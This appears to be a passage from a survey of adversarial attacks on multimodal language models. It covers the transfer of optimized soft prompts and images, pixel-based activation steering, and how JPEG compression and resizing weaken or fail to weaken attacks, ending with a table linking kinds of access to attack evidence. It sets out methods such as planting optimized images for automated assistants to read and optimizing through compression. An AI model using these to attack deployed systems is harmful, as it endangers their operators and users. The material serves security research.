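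√(2/(πH))

of the original. For H = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way.

Their experiments broadly agree. Soft prompts of 80 vectors mostly failed on independently trained models, even when the vectors had the right length. The soft prompts did transfer among the fine-tuned Llama 3 versions, whose internal vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Text suffixes that Gupta and colleagues optimized on pairs of vision-language models transferred to many of the others, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

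The explanation is less complete for images, because pixels are shared input just as text is, and optimized images have long transferred between image classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another reason, that there are so many possible images that the optimizer can easily find one that works on only one model. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with roughly 10^104 GCG suffixes.

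Later work supports this second account. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, trained single images on several models and reported some success on model designs not used in training. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) obtained much better transfer by restricting the set of allowed images and smoothing the loss. The 2024 attempts therefore failed partly because of how they searched for images. Schaeffer and colleagues had left this possibility open by not claiming that transferable images don't exist.

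If the target system runs a published model, an attacker can optimize an image on their own copy, so the attack doesn't need to transfer to a different model. The attacker can then send the image to the system or leave it where an automated assistant will read it. Even if the operator doesn't accept vectors as input, the image gives the attacker some control over the vectors the model receives.

### Steering through pixels

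Images can also produce some of the effects of activation steering. *VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025) optimized images to imitate steering vectors in two open models, and the images had nearly the same effect on behavior as the vectors.

*PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to protect privacy. It makes small changes to a photograph so that a model's description leaves out the person's age, race and similar traits. The changes push the model's activations in the direction of a steering vector. On InternVL3, the altered images removed 85.9% of such mentions, compared with 64.0% for the steering vector itself. On LLaVA-1.5, the vector removed more, 79.7% compared with 59.8% for the images. The altered images also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions, from 62.3% to 47.6% on LLaVA-1.5.

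The team then showed the same images to three commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the reduction in mentions, with random noise of the same strength for comparison.

| Model | Random noise | Optimized on LLaVA-1.5 | Optimized on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |

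Xing and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent, and the optimized images beat noise every time, but by only 3 to 14 percentage points. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, noise accounted for most of the effect. Someone who can only upload images to a closed model has much less control over it than these images gave over the models they were optimized for.

### What compression and resizing destroy

Services often compress or resize an image before the encoder receives it. JPEG compression describes each block of pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step for a fine pattern is 60, strengths of 10 and 25 both become 0, so an optimized change from 10 to 25 disappears.

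*MissClick* (2026) attacks models that work out where to click on a screen. Moderate JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attack's success rate from about 75% to below 21%, and to below 5% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong click. Both treatments also made the models less accurate on normal screens.

An attacker who knows about the compression can partly offset it by including it in the optimization. In *DRIFT* (2026), which disrupts robots that act on camera images, strong compression cut one attack's success rate to 2%, and accounting for the compression raised it to 28.7%. Zhang and colleagues got no such recovery from rounding their soft token to real tokens during training. JPEG's steps are much finer than the distances between tokens, so gradients remain a useful guide with JPEG.

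Compression barely weakens some attacks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) generates its changes to the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Under very heavy compression, the attack still made two robot models fail 90% and 100% of the time, compared with 23% and 14% without an attack. The changes are probably in larger features of the image, which JPEG preserves.

Resizing also distorts fine patterns, and services do it differently. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) inferred from outside how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 prepare images, so keeping these procedures secret gives limited protection. It also found that a change designed for one procedure may not survive the other.

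### Matching evidence to access

The table lists the evidence that bears most directly on each kind of access. "Encoder-limited" means evidence from optimized images or sounds.

| Access | What the user controls | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Input vectors, activations and weights | Soft, though fine-tuning usually shows the larger risk |
| Server that accepts prompt embeddings | Input vectors, sometimes including the system prompt and template | Soft |
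| Image or sound sent to a published model on someone else's server | Pixels or sound, which the server may compress | Encoder-limited, from attacks on the same model |
| Image or sound sent to a closed model | The same, but without gradients | Encoder-limited, from transfer to models the attacker has not optimized on |
| Image sent to a model with a finite codebook | A choice among discrete image tokens | Hard, from searches over image tokens |
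| Text only | Text that the tokenizer converts to tokens | Hard |
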